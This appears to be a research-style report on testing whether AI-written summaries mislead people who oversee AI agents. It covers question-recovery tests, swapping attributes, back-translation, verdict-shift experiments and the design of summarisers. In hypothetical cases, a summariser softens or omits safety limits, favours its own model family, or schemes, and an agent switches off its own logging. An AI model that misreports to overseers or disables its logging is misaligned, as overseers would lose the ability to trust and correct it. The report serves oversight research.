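Testers can also check whether the summariser read the source at all. On one set of questions, GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%, relying on search snippets for the rest. Giving Sonnet 5 the full documents and instructing it to match its claims to the evidence cut its share of materially smoothed conclusions from 61% to 25%. Neither step alone achieved nearly as large a reduction. Inspecting a log of which files the summariser opened takes almost no effort, and it can save a tester from trying to fix the wording of a summary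 whose writer never saw the reviewer's note.

### Can a reader recover the question?

If a summary has kept its frame, a reader should be able to infer the oversight question from it. In a proposed question-recovery test, someone who doesn't know the oversight question reads the summary and writes down the question it seems to answer. A second person, who hasn't seen the summary, decides whether that matches the real question. No published study seems to have tried this test on summaries for overseers.

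The database summary discussed earlier reads, "The agent stayed within its permissions in 97% of tests, up from 95%; reviewers suggested follow-up on some cases." A stranger would most likely write "Is the agent getting better at respecting its permissions?" The summary fails because it doesn't mention a database, a request for access or any decision.

The longer version that met the frame specification does better, but not perfectly. It gives the breach count and the limit, and ends with the reviewer's view that "access should wait until somebody has explained the 12 cases". A stranger would probably write "Should the agent be given access?" and might add "to what?" The specification recorded the production database under the question, but the summary never mentions it. This is harmless for an overseer who asked the question yesterday, but could confuse a colleague who reads the summary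 next year. Changing "access" to "write access to the production database" would fix it.

Several readers should take the test, because a single guess proves little. The score is the share of readers who recover the question. A small group gives only a rough estimate: if 10 out of 20 readers succeed, the true rate could plausibly be from 27% to 73%. It also helps to give the reviewer's note to other readers. If they can't recover the question either, the summariser didn't cause the problem.

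A summariser can pass this test just by stating the question. "On whether to grant write access: the agent stayed within its permissions in 97% of tests, up from 95%" would score full marks and mislead the overseer just as much as before. The tester should therefore also ask readers what standard the summary uses to judge the result. They would name the predecessor, which would reveal that the limit is missing.

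AI models can replace the readers and make the test much cheaper, but they may answer from reports they have seen before instead of from the summary. A model that has seen many reports on agents' permissions might name a decision about access as the next step, even if nothing in the summary suggests one. Running the test on a few summaries written for quite different questions would reveal this, because the model would keep giving the same answer.

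### Changing one detail of the source

Some changes of frame can be seen only by comparing how the summariser treats similar cases. To find them, a tester makes two versions of a source that differ in one attribute, has the summariser condense both, and compares the summaries.

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) used the records of 617 older people receiving care in London. Llama 3 tidied each record and then wrote a version with the person's gender swapped, for example changing Mrs Smith to Mr Smith but keeping the reduced mobility. Rickman had already removed records that would describe a different situation after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. A program then discarded any pair whose sentences did not match in number and length. Four models summarised both versions of each record at six length settings, producing 29,616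 summaries.

Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences by gender. Google's Gemma wrote more about physical and mental health in its summaries of men, described men's conditions more directly, and played down women's needs more often. Its summaries of men were also more negative. Because councils allocate care by need, a more negative summary helps the person it describes, and a woman whose summary sounds more cheerful may get less care. A tester who assumed that positive wording was favourable would have wrongly concluded that the bias favoured women.

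Rickman also tested the measuring tools before using them. One of three sentiment measures gave different scores to the original records and to copies in which only the gender had been changed. Rickman dropped it because it might itself have caused any difference it found between the summaries. The same precaution would suit every test that relies on an AI labeller.

For AI oversight, the obvious attribute to swap is the agent's maker. A tester could attribute the same 400 test results to the summariser's own model family in one version and to a competitor's in the other. This would give some evidence on whether the summariser is more lenient when it summarises results from its own family. Suppose the tester has 100 such pairs, and in 20 of them the summariser keeps the reviewer's condition in only one version. If it drops the condition for its own family in 16 of the 20 and for the competitor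 in 4, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 1.2% of the time. The tester should also have the summariser summarise some unchanged sources twice, to see how much the wording varies between runs.

The method is weak because it only compares summaries with each other. If the summariser drops the safety limit from both versions, they match and the test finds nothing. A clean result like Llama 3's means only that the summaries treat men and women alike, and they could all be poor. Llama 3 had also written both versions of the records, so it may be more even-handed with its own prose than with a social worker's. The test can also detect bias only in the attribute the tester chooses to vary.

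### Translating back

Translators have long checked a translation by having someone who hasn't seen the original translate it back, then comparing the result with the original. Brislin (1970) studied this method in *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research*, with 94 bilinguals at the University of Guam who between them spoke ten languages.

Nobody can reconstruct 400 test logs from one sentence, but a writer can reconstruct the short passage that mattered most. For the database agent, that is the reviewer's note. Someone who has read only the summary might write:

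> The agent now complies in 97% of tests, up from 95%. I suggest that somebody looks at a few of the remaining cases.

The reviewer had actually written that access should wait until somebody has explained the 12 cases. The two notes would lead to different decisions, and someone with no training in framing could see that by comparing them. The comparer can score the differences with the same marks as before: kept, weakened, replaced or missing. This test takes the most work because it needs a writer and a comparer for every summary, so it makes sense only for important decisions or a small sample.

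A bad summary can still pass a back-translation test. Brislin warned that two translators may share a rule for pairing words that aren't equivalent. If both always pair English *friend* with Spanish *amigo*, the back-translation will match the original even if a Spanish reader understands the text differently. A good back-translator can also make sense of a poor translation and repair it without noticing.

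Both problems are likely when AI models write and reverse the summary. Suppose the summariser habitually shortens "access should wait until somebody has explained this" to "follow-up", and the model that reverses the summary expands "follow-up" back to the original wording. The reconstruction then matches the reviewer's note nearly word for word, and the summary gets a perfect result on the test. But the overseer, who doesn't know this shorthand, still reads "follow-up" as optional.

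Using a different model for the return trip should help, but perhaps less than expected, because Vijay and colleagues found that the models they studied had converged strongly on the same vocabulary for divisive topics. A person who has never seen the source is a safer choice. The test can also wrongly flag a good summary, since a clumsy writer can lose something the summary had kept. Trying the procedure on a few summaries already known to be good would help reveal this problem.

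Besides comparing the texts, Brislin looked at how people responded to the original and the translation, and concluded that their responses can show whether the two texts are equivalent. These people don't share the translators' habits, so their responses can reveal an error that back-translation misses.

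## Testing whether the summary changes the verdict

The most direct test of a summary, suggested by Brislin's interest in how people respond to two texts, is to give it to overseers and see what they decide. Comparing the summary with its source can show that a summariser replaced the safety limit with the predecessor's result, but not whether anybody approved an agent because of it. To find that out, a company has to measure the *verdict shift*, the difference between the verdicts people reach from the summary and from the source.

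Nobody appears to have published an experiment that measures whether summaries change the verdicts of people who oversee AI systems, so the design below is a proposal based on standard methods. The nearest evidence comes from studies of shoppers, search users, people with medical training and language models.

### The basic experiment

A program randomly assigns overseers to read the source, the summary, or both. Everyone answers the same oversight question, such as whether to give the agent write access, and says how confident they are. Because the assignment is random, a difference between groups that is too large to be luck must come from what they read. If 60% of summary readers and 30% of source readers approve write access, the verdict shift is 30 percentage points.

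The approval rate can stay the same while the verdicts get worse. If a summariser leads people to approve five more unsafe agents and five fewer safe ones, the rate doesn't change, but ten more verdicts are wrong. The test therefore needs some agents that should be approved and some that should be rejected. Someone should settle the right verdicts beforehand, either from company policy or by asking a panel that has the full source and plenty of time.

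Some mistakes also do more harm than others. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) defines the loss from bad presentation as the gap between what people would gain by using the AI's information rationally and what they gain in practice. For example, suppose a company gains 1 unit by approving a safe agent, loses 4 by approving an unsafe one, and gains nothing by refusing. It has 50 agents of each kind. Rational readers of the summaries would approve 45 safe agents and 5 unsafe ones, for a payoff of 45 − 20 = 25. Real readers approve 48 safe agents and 12 unsafe ones, for a payoff of 48 − 48 = 0. The approval rate rises only from 50% to 60%, but the company does no better than if it had refused every agent without reading the summaries.

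Confidence matters because a summary may make overseers more confident in their verdict without changing it. An overseer who is 60% sure may ask a colleague or open the logs, while one who is 95% sure probably won't. Comparing average confidence with the share of correct verdicts shows whether that confidence is justified.

The source group is a good benchmark only if its members have time to read the source. People given ten minutes to read the logs of 400 tests may well do worse than people given a decent summary. Researchers can give the source group ample time to measure how far the summary departs from a careful reading, or give everyone the same ten minutes to measure which material serves a busy overseer better. A summary could do badly on the first test and well on the second.

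The program should record who in the group with both texts opens the logs. If only one person in ten does, the group's verdicts will resemble those of the summary readers because most people skipped the logs, and the company shouldn't conclude that the logs don't help.

### Separating wording from omission

A summary differs from its source in wording, content and length, so a 30-point shift could come from any of them. The company needs to know which one caused it, because rewording a sentence won't restore a missing safety limit.

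A fact-matched version helps to separate the causes. It contains the same facts as the summary, but in the source's terms. For the database agent it might read:

> The agent breached its permissions in 3% of tests, down from 5%; reviewers suggested follow-up on some cases.

This omits the same facts as the original summary. If it leads to fewer approvals, the wording must be responsible. Another group can read the 50-word summary that met the frame specification, which restores the missing facts. The results might look like this (all the figures are invented):

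| What the overseers read | Share who approve |
|---|---|
| The original summary | 60% |
| The same facts, described as breaches | 52% |
| The summary that meets the frame specification | 33% |
| The full source, with ample time | 30% |

In this example, wording accounts for 8 of the 30 points. Restoring the missing facts removes another 19, and the last 3 come from other details that careful readers find in the logs. The company should then improve which facts its summariser selects before it works on whether results are worded as success or failure percentages.

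Testing the effect of emphasis requires a different pair of texts. Both should contain every fact in the fuller summary, but one should open with the safety limit and the other with the improvement on the predecessor. Any difference in approval then comes from order and prominence.

Stance is harder to match. "The reviewer suggested follow-up" and "the reviewer wants access to wait" differ in force, but an overseer would also learn different things from them about what the reviewer wants. An experimenter could reasonably treat that difference as wording or as content, and should decide which before seeing the results. It also helps to have two outsiders list the facts in each version and check that the lists agree.

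### How many verdicts the test needs

For a comparison between two groups of equal size, the usual approximation for the number of verdicts in each is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two approval rates. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5% test, which would report a difference 5% of the time if there were none. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. To detect a fall in approval from 50% to 40%, each group needs about 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01 = 385 verdicts.

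Ten points is a sensible difference to plan for because the average effect of attribute framing would produce roughly that change in a borderline case. But if wording affected overseers' decisions as little as it affected people's intentions in the food studies, approval would change by only two points. Detecting that change would take about 9,800 verdicts per group, and an experiment with 385 per group would probably miss it.

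A finding of no significant difference is only weak evidence that a summary is harmless, and showing that it is harmless takes more data. If 385 people read each version and exactly half of each group approve, the 95% confidence interval for the difference still runs from about −7 to +7 percentage points, so the summary could be changing seven verdicts in every hundred.

An equivalence test handles this properly. The company first chooses the largest shift it would tolerate, and it concludes that the versions are equivalent only if the data rule out a bigger shift in either direction. For a margin of 5 points, with a 5% error rate on each side and 80% power, each group needs

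(1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,713 verdicts

if approval is around 50% and there is no true difference. If the summary really does raise approval by 2 points, only 3 points of the margin remain, and the requirement doubles to about 3,400. With a margin of 10 points and no true difference, 429 would be enough. That might do for decisions that are easy to reverse, but in decisions about production databases it would let a summary tip one case in ten.

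### Several cases per overseer

Few companies have 385 overseers, let alone 1,713, but each overseer can judge several cases. Twenty verdicts from one person give less information than twenty from different people, because a strict overseer tends to be strict every time. The standard correction multiplies the required number of verdicts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases per person and ρ is the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from differences between people. With 20 cases each and a ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. Each group then needs 1,117 verdicts instead of 385, but 56 overseers can provide them.

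A crossover design is more efficient. Each overseer reads some cases as summaries and others as sources, but never the same case twice, and the program rotates the materials so that each case appears in both forms. A strict overseer is strict on both sides of the comparison, so the strictness cancels out. With the same ρ, 35 overseers in total would be enough if each judged ten cases in each form and the summary affected everyone about equally. The drawback is that overseers learn as they go, so someone who has just found an alarming breach in the raw logs may read the next summary more suspiciously than they would at work. Randomising the order spreads this effect across the cases but doesn't remove it.

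The number of cases matters as much as the number of overseers. If the verdict shift varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average shift over 20 cases has a standard error of at least 3.4 points, however many overseers take part. Once a test has a few dozen overseers, writing more cases usually helps more than recruiting more overseers.

For some decisions, only a few people are qualified. If eight experts each judge 20 cases, they supply 80 verdicts per version, which under the same assumptions could be enough to detect a fall in approval from 50% to about 30%. Leaving out a safety limit might have an effect that large, but reporting successes instead of breaches probably wouldn't. To show equivalence within 5 percentage points, each expert would have to judge nearly 400 cases.

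The company can learn more from its experts by also asking for a rating, such as how safe it would be to grant access on a scale from 0 to 100. A yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish a narrow yes from an emphatic one. If opinions follow a bell curve, an experiment using ratings needs about 245 people per group to detect an effect that would require 385 using verdicts. The verdict still has to be the main result, because ratings can change without changing any decision.

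The company could also run the full experiment on engineers who can read the logs but don't normally make these decisions, then give the experts a smaller set of the same cases. The physicians in McNeil and colleagues' cancer study responded to wording about as much as the patients did, so there is some reason to expect the engineers' results to hold for the experts. If the experts' results show the opposite effect, the company should trust those results over the engineers' and collect more cases.

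### Shoppers who read the review or the summary

The experiment closest to this design involved shopping. Alessa and colleagues added it to their paper on changed framing after a reviewer of an early version objected that they had never tested whether the changes affected anybody's decisions. They chose AI summaries that framed neutral or negative product reviews positively, and compared them with the original reviews. According to UC San Diego, 70 people took part, and the products included headsets, headlamps and radios.

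People said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time after reading the summary and 52.3% after reading the original, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. The abstract of Alessa and colleagues' published paper describes people as "32% more likely" to purchase, but 32 is the percentage-point gap between the rounded rates of 84% and 52%. The relative increase, from 52.3% to 83.7%, is 60%.

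The result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The reported test statistic (a chi-squared of 78) implies about 690 choices, or roughly ten per person. A chi-squared test treats these choices as independent, which overstates the evidence. But even if half the variation came from differences between people, the corrected statistic would be about 14, still far above what chance would normally produce.

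The team picked summaries with an extreme change, so the 31-point shift is better read as the damage when a summary reverses a review's impression than as the effect of summaries in general. In the first version of the study, only about 4% of each model's review summaries made a neutral or negative review positive. If the other 96% had no effect, reading summaries instead of reviews would raise purchases by about 1.3 points overall. Summaries may even lower purchases, because Alessa and colleagues found that models more often made positive reviews neutral, in 6% to 21% of cases.

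The form of the question may also have enlarged the gap. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* describes participants choosing between two manufacturers of the same product, which would explain why about half the choices went to products with lukewarm or bad reviews. When two headlamps seem equally good, a slight preference can settle the choice, and participants were willing to pay only 4.5% more for the favourably summarised product. An overseer choosing between two similar agents could be swayed just as easily, whereas one who compares a single agent with a 1% limit has a firmer standard to judge by.

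The experiment had no fact-matched version, so it can't separate cheerful wording from missing complaints. It does show that the combination can change choices.

### Summaries on a page of search results

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment, showing 2,004 people mock search results on four debated health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, while others had one at the top or in the middle that stressed either benefits or harms. The team registered its main hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to selectively report favorable results.

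People who read a summary about benefits had attitudes about 0.25 standard deviations more favourable than people who saw no summary, and those who read one about harms had attitudes about 0.27 less favourable. These effects are close to the average sizes for attribute framing and for spin in medical abstracts. Everyone could also see the ordinary search results, so the comparison resembles one between people who read only the source and people who read both the source and a summary. The summary influenced people even with other information on the same page, though a page of search results is much easier to take in than 400 test logs.

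The effects on intentions and policy support were less consistent. Summaries of harms moved intentions by 0.21 standard deviations and policy support by 0.23. Summaries of benefits moved them by only 0.09 and 0.04, neither distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two kinds of summary was not significant, so these results don't show that favourable summaries are safer. Still, the pattern resembles that of the food studies, which is another reason to ask overseers for a verdict as well as an opinion.

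Most of these results can't separate the effect of emphasis from the effect of content, because a summary of benefits and a summary of harms contain different facts. The placement test comes closer to isolating prominence. Putting the summary at the top instead of the middle strengthened its overall effect on attitudes, by 0.17 standard deviations for harms and a non-significant 0.10 for benefits. Placement had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support. This evidence suggests that a summary's position on an overseer's screen matters less than its content.

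People who trusted AI more were also more influenced on several measures. An oversight experiment should therefore measure participants' trust in AI before they see any summaries, since enthusiasts and sceptics could shift their verdicts quite differently.

The test could also vary the authorship label. *When AI Disclosure Backfires* describes a field experiment on an Asian car-sales platform in which review summaries carried a human label, an AI label or no label. The experiment separately varied whether the summaries covered good and bad points or only good ones. Varying both lets the experimenter separate distrust of the writer from the effect of the text. Overseers who know that an AI wrote the summary may already discount it, in which case a test that hides the author would overestimate the harm.

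### Clinical questions with AI advice

Cheng and colleagues came closer to testing expert judgement by recruiting 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered each question from the US medical licensing examination, read an AI analysis, and could then change their answer. Across 939 responses, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but in an average of 2.81% of cases, participants changed a correct answer to a wrong one. That rate ranged from zero with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 6.6% with a small model.

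Cheng and colleagues link these harmful changes to the models' language. In one case, the patient had earwax but reported hearing well. The AI wrote that the wax might be contributing to undiagnosed hearing loss, and a participant who had the right answer changed it for fear of missing something. An overseer could react the same way to a vivid but improbable risk in a summary, so a changed frame can also cause wrongful refusals.

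The study can't show how many changes the wording caused, because each analysis also recommended an answer. When the AI's answer was wrong, 10.3% of people who had started with the right answer changed to a wrong one, and the bad recommendation alone could explain that. But 5.6% did so even when the AI's answer was right. Something other than the recommendation must have caused those changes, but it may have been ordinary second thoughts. The study can't rule that out because no group reconsidered its answers without reading an analysis. Participants also explained their changes after learning the correct answers, when it is easy to blame a misleading phrase.

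A group that received the same recommendation and facts in different words would have settled much of this. Boutron and colleagues' trial of cancer abstracts came closer to that comparison, but it measured clinicians' opinions of a treatment rather than their decisions about a patient.

### Models in place of readers

Collecting thousands of verdicts from people is expensive. A cheaper option is to use a *model reader*, an AI model that stands in for the human overseer. A 2026 experiment used model readers to study summaries as a way to oversee automated research. The researchers invented 48 languages. For each, a strong model studied 100 translated phrases and wrote a short summary of the grammar. A weaker model, Gemma-3-12B, then translated 40 new phrases using the summary, the 100 examples or both. A glossary supplied the vocabulary in every condition.

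The three groups were the same as in the basic experiment. The weaker model translated 43% of phrases correctly with the best summary, 40% with the examples and 50% with both. The difference between the summary and the examples was within the margin of error, so a 150-token summary did about as well as the whole source. A summary of the wrong language didn't help, which confirms that the content mattered.

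In the same experiment, the best summary helped the weaker model more than the complete rulebook from which the languages were built. This could have been because the summary left out confusing rules or because it explained the rules better. To find out, the researchers made a fact-matched comparison by cutting the rulebook down to the rules in the summary. The summary still did better, so its advantage came from its wording. Rewording can therefore help a reader as well as mislead one, and a large difference between two fact-matched versions doesn't by itself show which version is at fault.

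The results also depended on the task. Longer summaries eventually made the weaker model's translations worse, but they did not harm its ability to judge someone else's translations. An even weaker reader could not use the summaries to translate at all, yet they helped it judge translations. Overseers mostly judge work that others have done, so a test should measure how well the summary helps them do that. A quiz on the summary's contents could rank summarisers differently.

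Grammar has right answers, however, and nobody has a stake in whether a verb comes at the end of a sentence. The researchers also assumed that the summariser was not scheming. Their experiment measures whether a summary conveys information to a reader, but it can't show whether a persuasive frame would change that reader's verdict. The same is true of *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, whose model readers answered factual questions about coding work.

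Framing affects language models' decisions. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two options in moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. They then rewrote the cases to favour the option each model had rejected, while trying to keep the facts the same. On average, the models changed 28.6% of their decisions.

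Much of the 28.6% was instability under any rewording. The team also tried ordinary paraphrases with no intended frame, and these changed about 18% of decisions across its three main models, so framing explains perhaps ten points of the total. Appeals to particular values had the strongest effect, changing 36% to 47% of decisions, about twice as many as paraphrasing did. Vivid wording changed no more decisions than paraphrasing. Some of the rewritten cases also arguably changed the facts. In one, "a post with harmful ideology" became "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a sensible reader might treat those posts differently.

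Anyone who uses model readers to test a summariser should copy the paraphrase control. Without it, they could blame the summariser for changes that any rewording would have caused. They should report both the number of changed decisions and the net movement towards approval.

Models respond to frames, but not necessarily as people do. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for eight cognitive biases and found average susceptibility rates from 17.8% to 57.3%. The choice of model reader could therefore change the estimated verdict shift severalfold. Larger models were generally less susceptible, so the most capable model may be a poor substitute for an overseer. If it notices that a summary omits a safety limit, its verdict may not change, and the test would pass a summary that would mislead a tired manager.

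Instructing a model to behave like a person only partly helps. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) found that models usually remembered far more than people did, even when prompted to imitate a person with limited memory. Forcing a model to condense what it had read into four short slots brought its recall closer to people's, but its detailed pattern of errors still differed. This matters when an overseer reads a summary in the morning and decides from memory in the afternoon, because a model reader still has every word in front of it.

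Leong, Tomlin and Linzen (2026) found a similar split in *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators*. Some simulated users matched people's overall accuracy, and some were affected as much as people were by repeated facts or competing information. None matched people on particular questions, because people misremembered facts while the models forgot them. An overseer might misremember the predecessor's 95% as the required standard and confidently approve the agent, whereas a model that had forgotten the figure would have no basis for that confidence.

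If the same holds for framing, model readers could estimate the average verdict shift fairly well and still flag the wrong summaries as misleading. To check this against human readers, an experimenter would need about 193 verdicts on each summary and another 193 on its source to measure that summary's verdict shift to within 10 points. For 20 summaries, that comes to 7,720 verdicts, several times as many as the basic experiment needs.

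For now, model readers are most useful for piloting the human experiment. They can show that an oversight question is ambiguous, or that two versions meant to contain the same facts support different answers to a factual quiz. A company can fix these problems first, then use its overseers' limited time on versions that differ only in the intended way.

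## Writing, presenting and checking summaries in use

A company that finds a verdict shift in its tests can change the summariser's instructions, the page overseers read, or the checks it makes afterwards. New instructions take the least work, but general requests for neutrality seem to have very little effect.

### Instructions to the summariser

Alessa and colleagues tried 15 ways to stop summaries from changing the tone of a text or neglecting parts of it. The simplest was an awareness prompt, which told the model to be unbiased, preserve the original sentiment and avoid omitting the middle. With Llama-3-8B, the share of summaries whose tone changed went from 21.9% to 21.0% for news and from 14.5% to 15.2% for reviews. Both changes are small enough to be chance. With the same prompt, the rate for reviews fell from 34.5% to 25.5% for Phi-3-mini but rose from 14.9% to 24.0% for Llama-3.2-3B,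 so a company that switches models has to test its prompt again.

Another method made negative words less likely by multiplying their probabilities by 0.3 each time the model generated a word. It produced the lowest rate of changed tone in Llama-3-8B's review summaries, 13.6%, but the rate on news rose to 24.9%. The share of review summaries that favoured the opening of the text also rose, from 7.0% to 18.4%. The reweighting may not have caused that increase, since the share rose with all 15 methods on Llama-3-8B, even those meant to lower it. Some other difference from the original runs, such as longer summaries, could explain it.

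The method has a worse problem in oversight. A report on the database agent would include negative words such as "breach" and "unauthorised", and a summariser that avoids them could score better on tone while hiding what the overseer most needs to know.

Telling the summariser exactly which words to keep looks more promising. Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025), in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, wanted summaries to keep the moral judgements in news articles. They listed the morally loaded words in each article, then asked a language model to keep as many as it could in a 200-word summary. The list came from the model itself, from people who had marked up the articles, or from a smaller model trained on such markings. For comparison, they asked the model simply to summarise the article, and separately to preserve its moral framing without a list of words.

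Crowd workers highlighted the morally framed passages in 60 articles and rated how well each summary preserved them, from 1 to 5. The plain request scored 3.15 and the direct request 3.22, which was not a significant improvement. The trained model's list scored 3.40 and the human list 3.33, both significantly higher than the plain request. The differences were larger when eight media experts rated summaries of 24 of the articles. They gave the plain request 2.83, the direct request 3.46 and the trained model's list 3.96.

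The experts noticed that the summariser sometimes added moral language to neutral passages. This complaint made up 14% of their comments on the direct request and 23% when the model made its own list, but only 2% when it used the trained model's list. A long list can also crowd out the main point. The human list was the longest, and it did worst of the five methods when a worker had highlighted only one to three passages.

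These were news articles and the models are now old, but a company could copy the two steps. In place of moral words, the list would contain conditions, doubts and objections. An instruction might read:

> Copy out every sentence where someone sets a condition, expresses doubt or objects, and name the writer. Then summarise the source for the question below in at most 100 words. Keep the original wording of any listed sentence that could change the answer. If the source lacks something the specification asks for, write "not stated in the source".

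The list itself needs checking, because in Liscio and colleagues' crowd ratings, summaries based on the model's own list did no better than plain ones. For an important decision, a person should read the source's conclusions and add anything missing to the list before the summariser starts writing.

### The question and the figures

The oversight question should appear at the top of the page in the overseer's own words. A program should paste it in from the frame specification, because a summariser that writes the question can also reword it. "Is the agent safe enough for write access?" could easily become "How well does the agent respect its permissions?" Including the question adds about a dozen words. Nobody seems to have tested whether this improves verdicts, and it doesn't guarantee that the text below answers the question. But an overseer who reads a question about safety followed by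 a figure about improvement has some chance of noticing the mismatch.

A summary should show the main figure both ways, as tests with a breach and tests without, next to the threshold. The best reason to do this is DeKay's experiment, in which spelling out both halves of each option removed more than half of the framing effect. The threshold should be in the same units as the figure. "12 breaches, against a limit of 4" is easier to judge than "12 breaches, against a limit of 1%", because the reader doesn't have to work out 1% of 400.

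Giving overseers more to read might weaken the effect of wording, even in summaries written without this care. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing*, looked for this weakening in 198 students. Each student made four choices between a sure option and a gamble, and could first open up to four of seven cards with details such as costs and the worst case. Students who opened no cards or one chose the sure option 69% of the time when the options described gains and 49% when they described losses. Decisions made after opening two or more cards showed no clear gap, though the groups were too small to rule out a gap of 10 points.

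Because the students chose how many cards to open, the experiment can't show that opening more cards made them less swayed by wording. People who like to read everything may be less swayed anyway. The loss scenarios also came last, when students were opening fewer cards, and covered different topics.

Chandramouli and Gernand also tested six language models, this time setting the limit on cards themselves. Without cards, the models' gaps between gain and loss wording ranged from 27 to 79 points. The gap was smaller in 17 of the 18 tests with cards, but clearly under 10 points in only two. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap grew again, from 36 points with two cards to 66 with four. Most of the cards also gave reasons against the gamble, so they may have pushed the models towards the sure option without making them less sensitive to wording. Extra reading is therefore a poor substitute for stating the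 figure as both a gain and a loss.

### Quotations, links and a random sample

Summaries should quote dissent and name the speaker. In the articles Liscio and colleagues studied, quotations made up 9% of the text but contained 16% of the morally loaded words. The articles averaged about four quotations each, while the plain summaries averaged about one. The experts sometimes said they preferred a summary because it kept a quotation. More quotations are not always better, though. The summaries based on the model's own list had the most, nearly four each, but the crowd rated them no higher than the plain ones.

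A program can easily check that every quotation appears word for word in the source, but it can't detect when the summariser has quoted a mild objection and left out a serious one.

Each figure and quotation should also link to the passage it came from, as the reports in Anthropic's monitoring system cite the interactions behind them. The best evidence for this comes from fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, people judged whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. On 280 sentences for which an AI fact-checker had low confidence, people working alone were right 69.3% of the time. People who could also see the fact-checker's search results and the passages it selected were right 73.3% of the time.

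Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict as well as the evidence removed the benefit. People who saw all three reached 86% when the AI was right, compared with about 71% for people working alone, but they did significantly worse than people working alone when it was wrong. People who saw only the evidence gained eight points when the AI was right and lost nothing when it was wrong. This suggests that summaries should link to the test results and leave out any recommendation by the summariser.

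Overseers who do this work every day may gain less. When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with more practised raters, showing the evidence made no detectable difference. Showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence together lowered accuracy.

Links also take the overseer only to passages that the summariser selected. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a participant checking the work of a web-browsing AI agent complained, "We can only validate by the path they go through." The page should therefore include some source passages that a program has picked at random.

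A small random sample will often miss rare failures. If a program drew 20 of the database agent's 400 test logs, it would pick at least one of the 12 breaches only 46% of the time. It is better to attach all the known breaches and draw the random logs from the rest. Those logs might show something that nobody had classified as a breach, such as the agent switching off its own logging. At three minutes a log, reading 20 takes an hour, so most companies would do this only for decisions that are hard to reverse.

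### A second summary

A company can have two models summarise the same source separately, using the same specification, and then compare the summaries field by field. If one summary includes a safety limit and the other doesn't, the overseer knows to check the source for it. How much this helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each model omits the limit from 10% of its summaries. If the failures are independent, both omit it only 1% of the time. If the models fail on the same sources, both omit it 10% of the time, and the comparison catches none of the omissions.

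The other option is a pair of opposed summaries, one for approval and one against. Experiments with AI-written arguments are less encouraging about this option than the experiments with competing political frames. Jain and colleagues showed some raters two AI cases, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. The pair did not mislead raters when the AI's own verdict was wrong, but it also did not help them when the verdict was right. People who saw only the evidence did significantly better.

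In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in which people could question an AI model before answering difficult questions. Those who also read arguments for both possible answers got 73% right, and those who didn't got 69%. The model alone got 75%, so people would have done at least as well by accepting all its answers.

Raters can also fail to recognise a good alternative. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) showed people up to three candidate answers from an AI model in random order, each with a short rationale, without revealing which one the model preferred. When the preferred answer was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who chose a listed answer picked the right one only 11% of the time on a set of tasks about deception, and 16% on a set about emotional understanding. Perhaps the rationale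 for the preferred answer was more persuasive. If so, a pair of opposed summaries could contain one strong case and one weak one, and the overseer would mistake that difference for evidence.

Summaries that argue opposite sides double the reading and can give a weak case as much space as a strong one. For example, the argument for giving the database agent write access is that its breach rate fell from 5% to 3%, which deserves a sentence rather than half the page. Two independent summaries are safer, especially since a program can compare them and show the overseer only one unless they disagree.

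### Help that raises confidence but not accuracy

The greatest risk with all these additions is that overseers feel better informed without judging any better. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, 106 freelancers answered questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They read an answer from GPT-4, which was right three-quarters of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right.

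Half the participants also received AI-written suggestions about what to check. They got 73% of the questions right, against 74% for the others. Where GPT-4 had been wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Many participants treated a lack of contradiction as support. One participant who accepted a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". An overseer who opened the logs to verify the original database summary could easily do the same, because 388 of the 400 logs contain no breach. It would be better to search them for the strongest reason to refuse access.

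Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the study in which Bowman and colleagues had found a benefit from an unreliable AI assistant. On the exam questions, people were most often right when they asked the assistant nothing, and their correct answers followed shorter conversations than their wrong ones. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest, a strategy that stops working when the overseer knows none of the answers. The questions about long stories did not show the same pattern.

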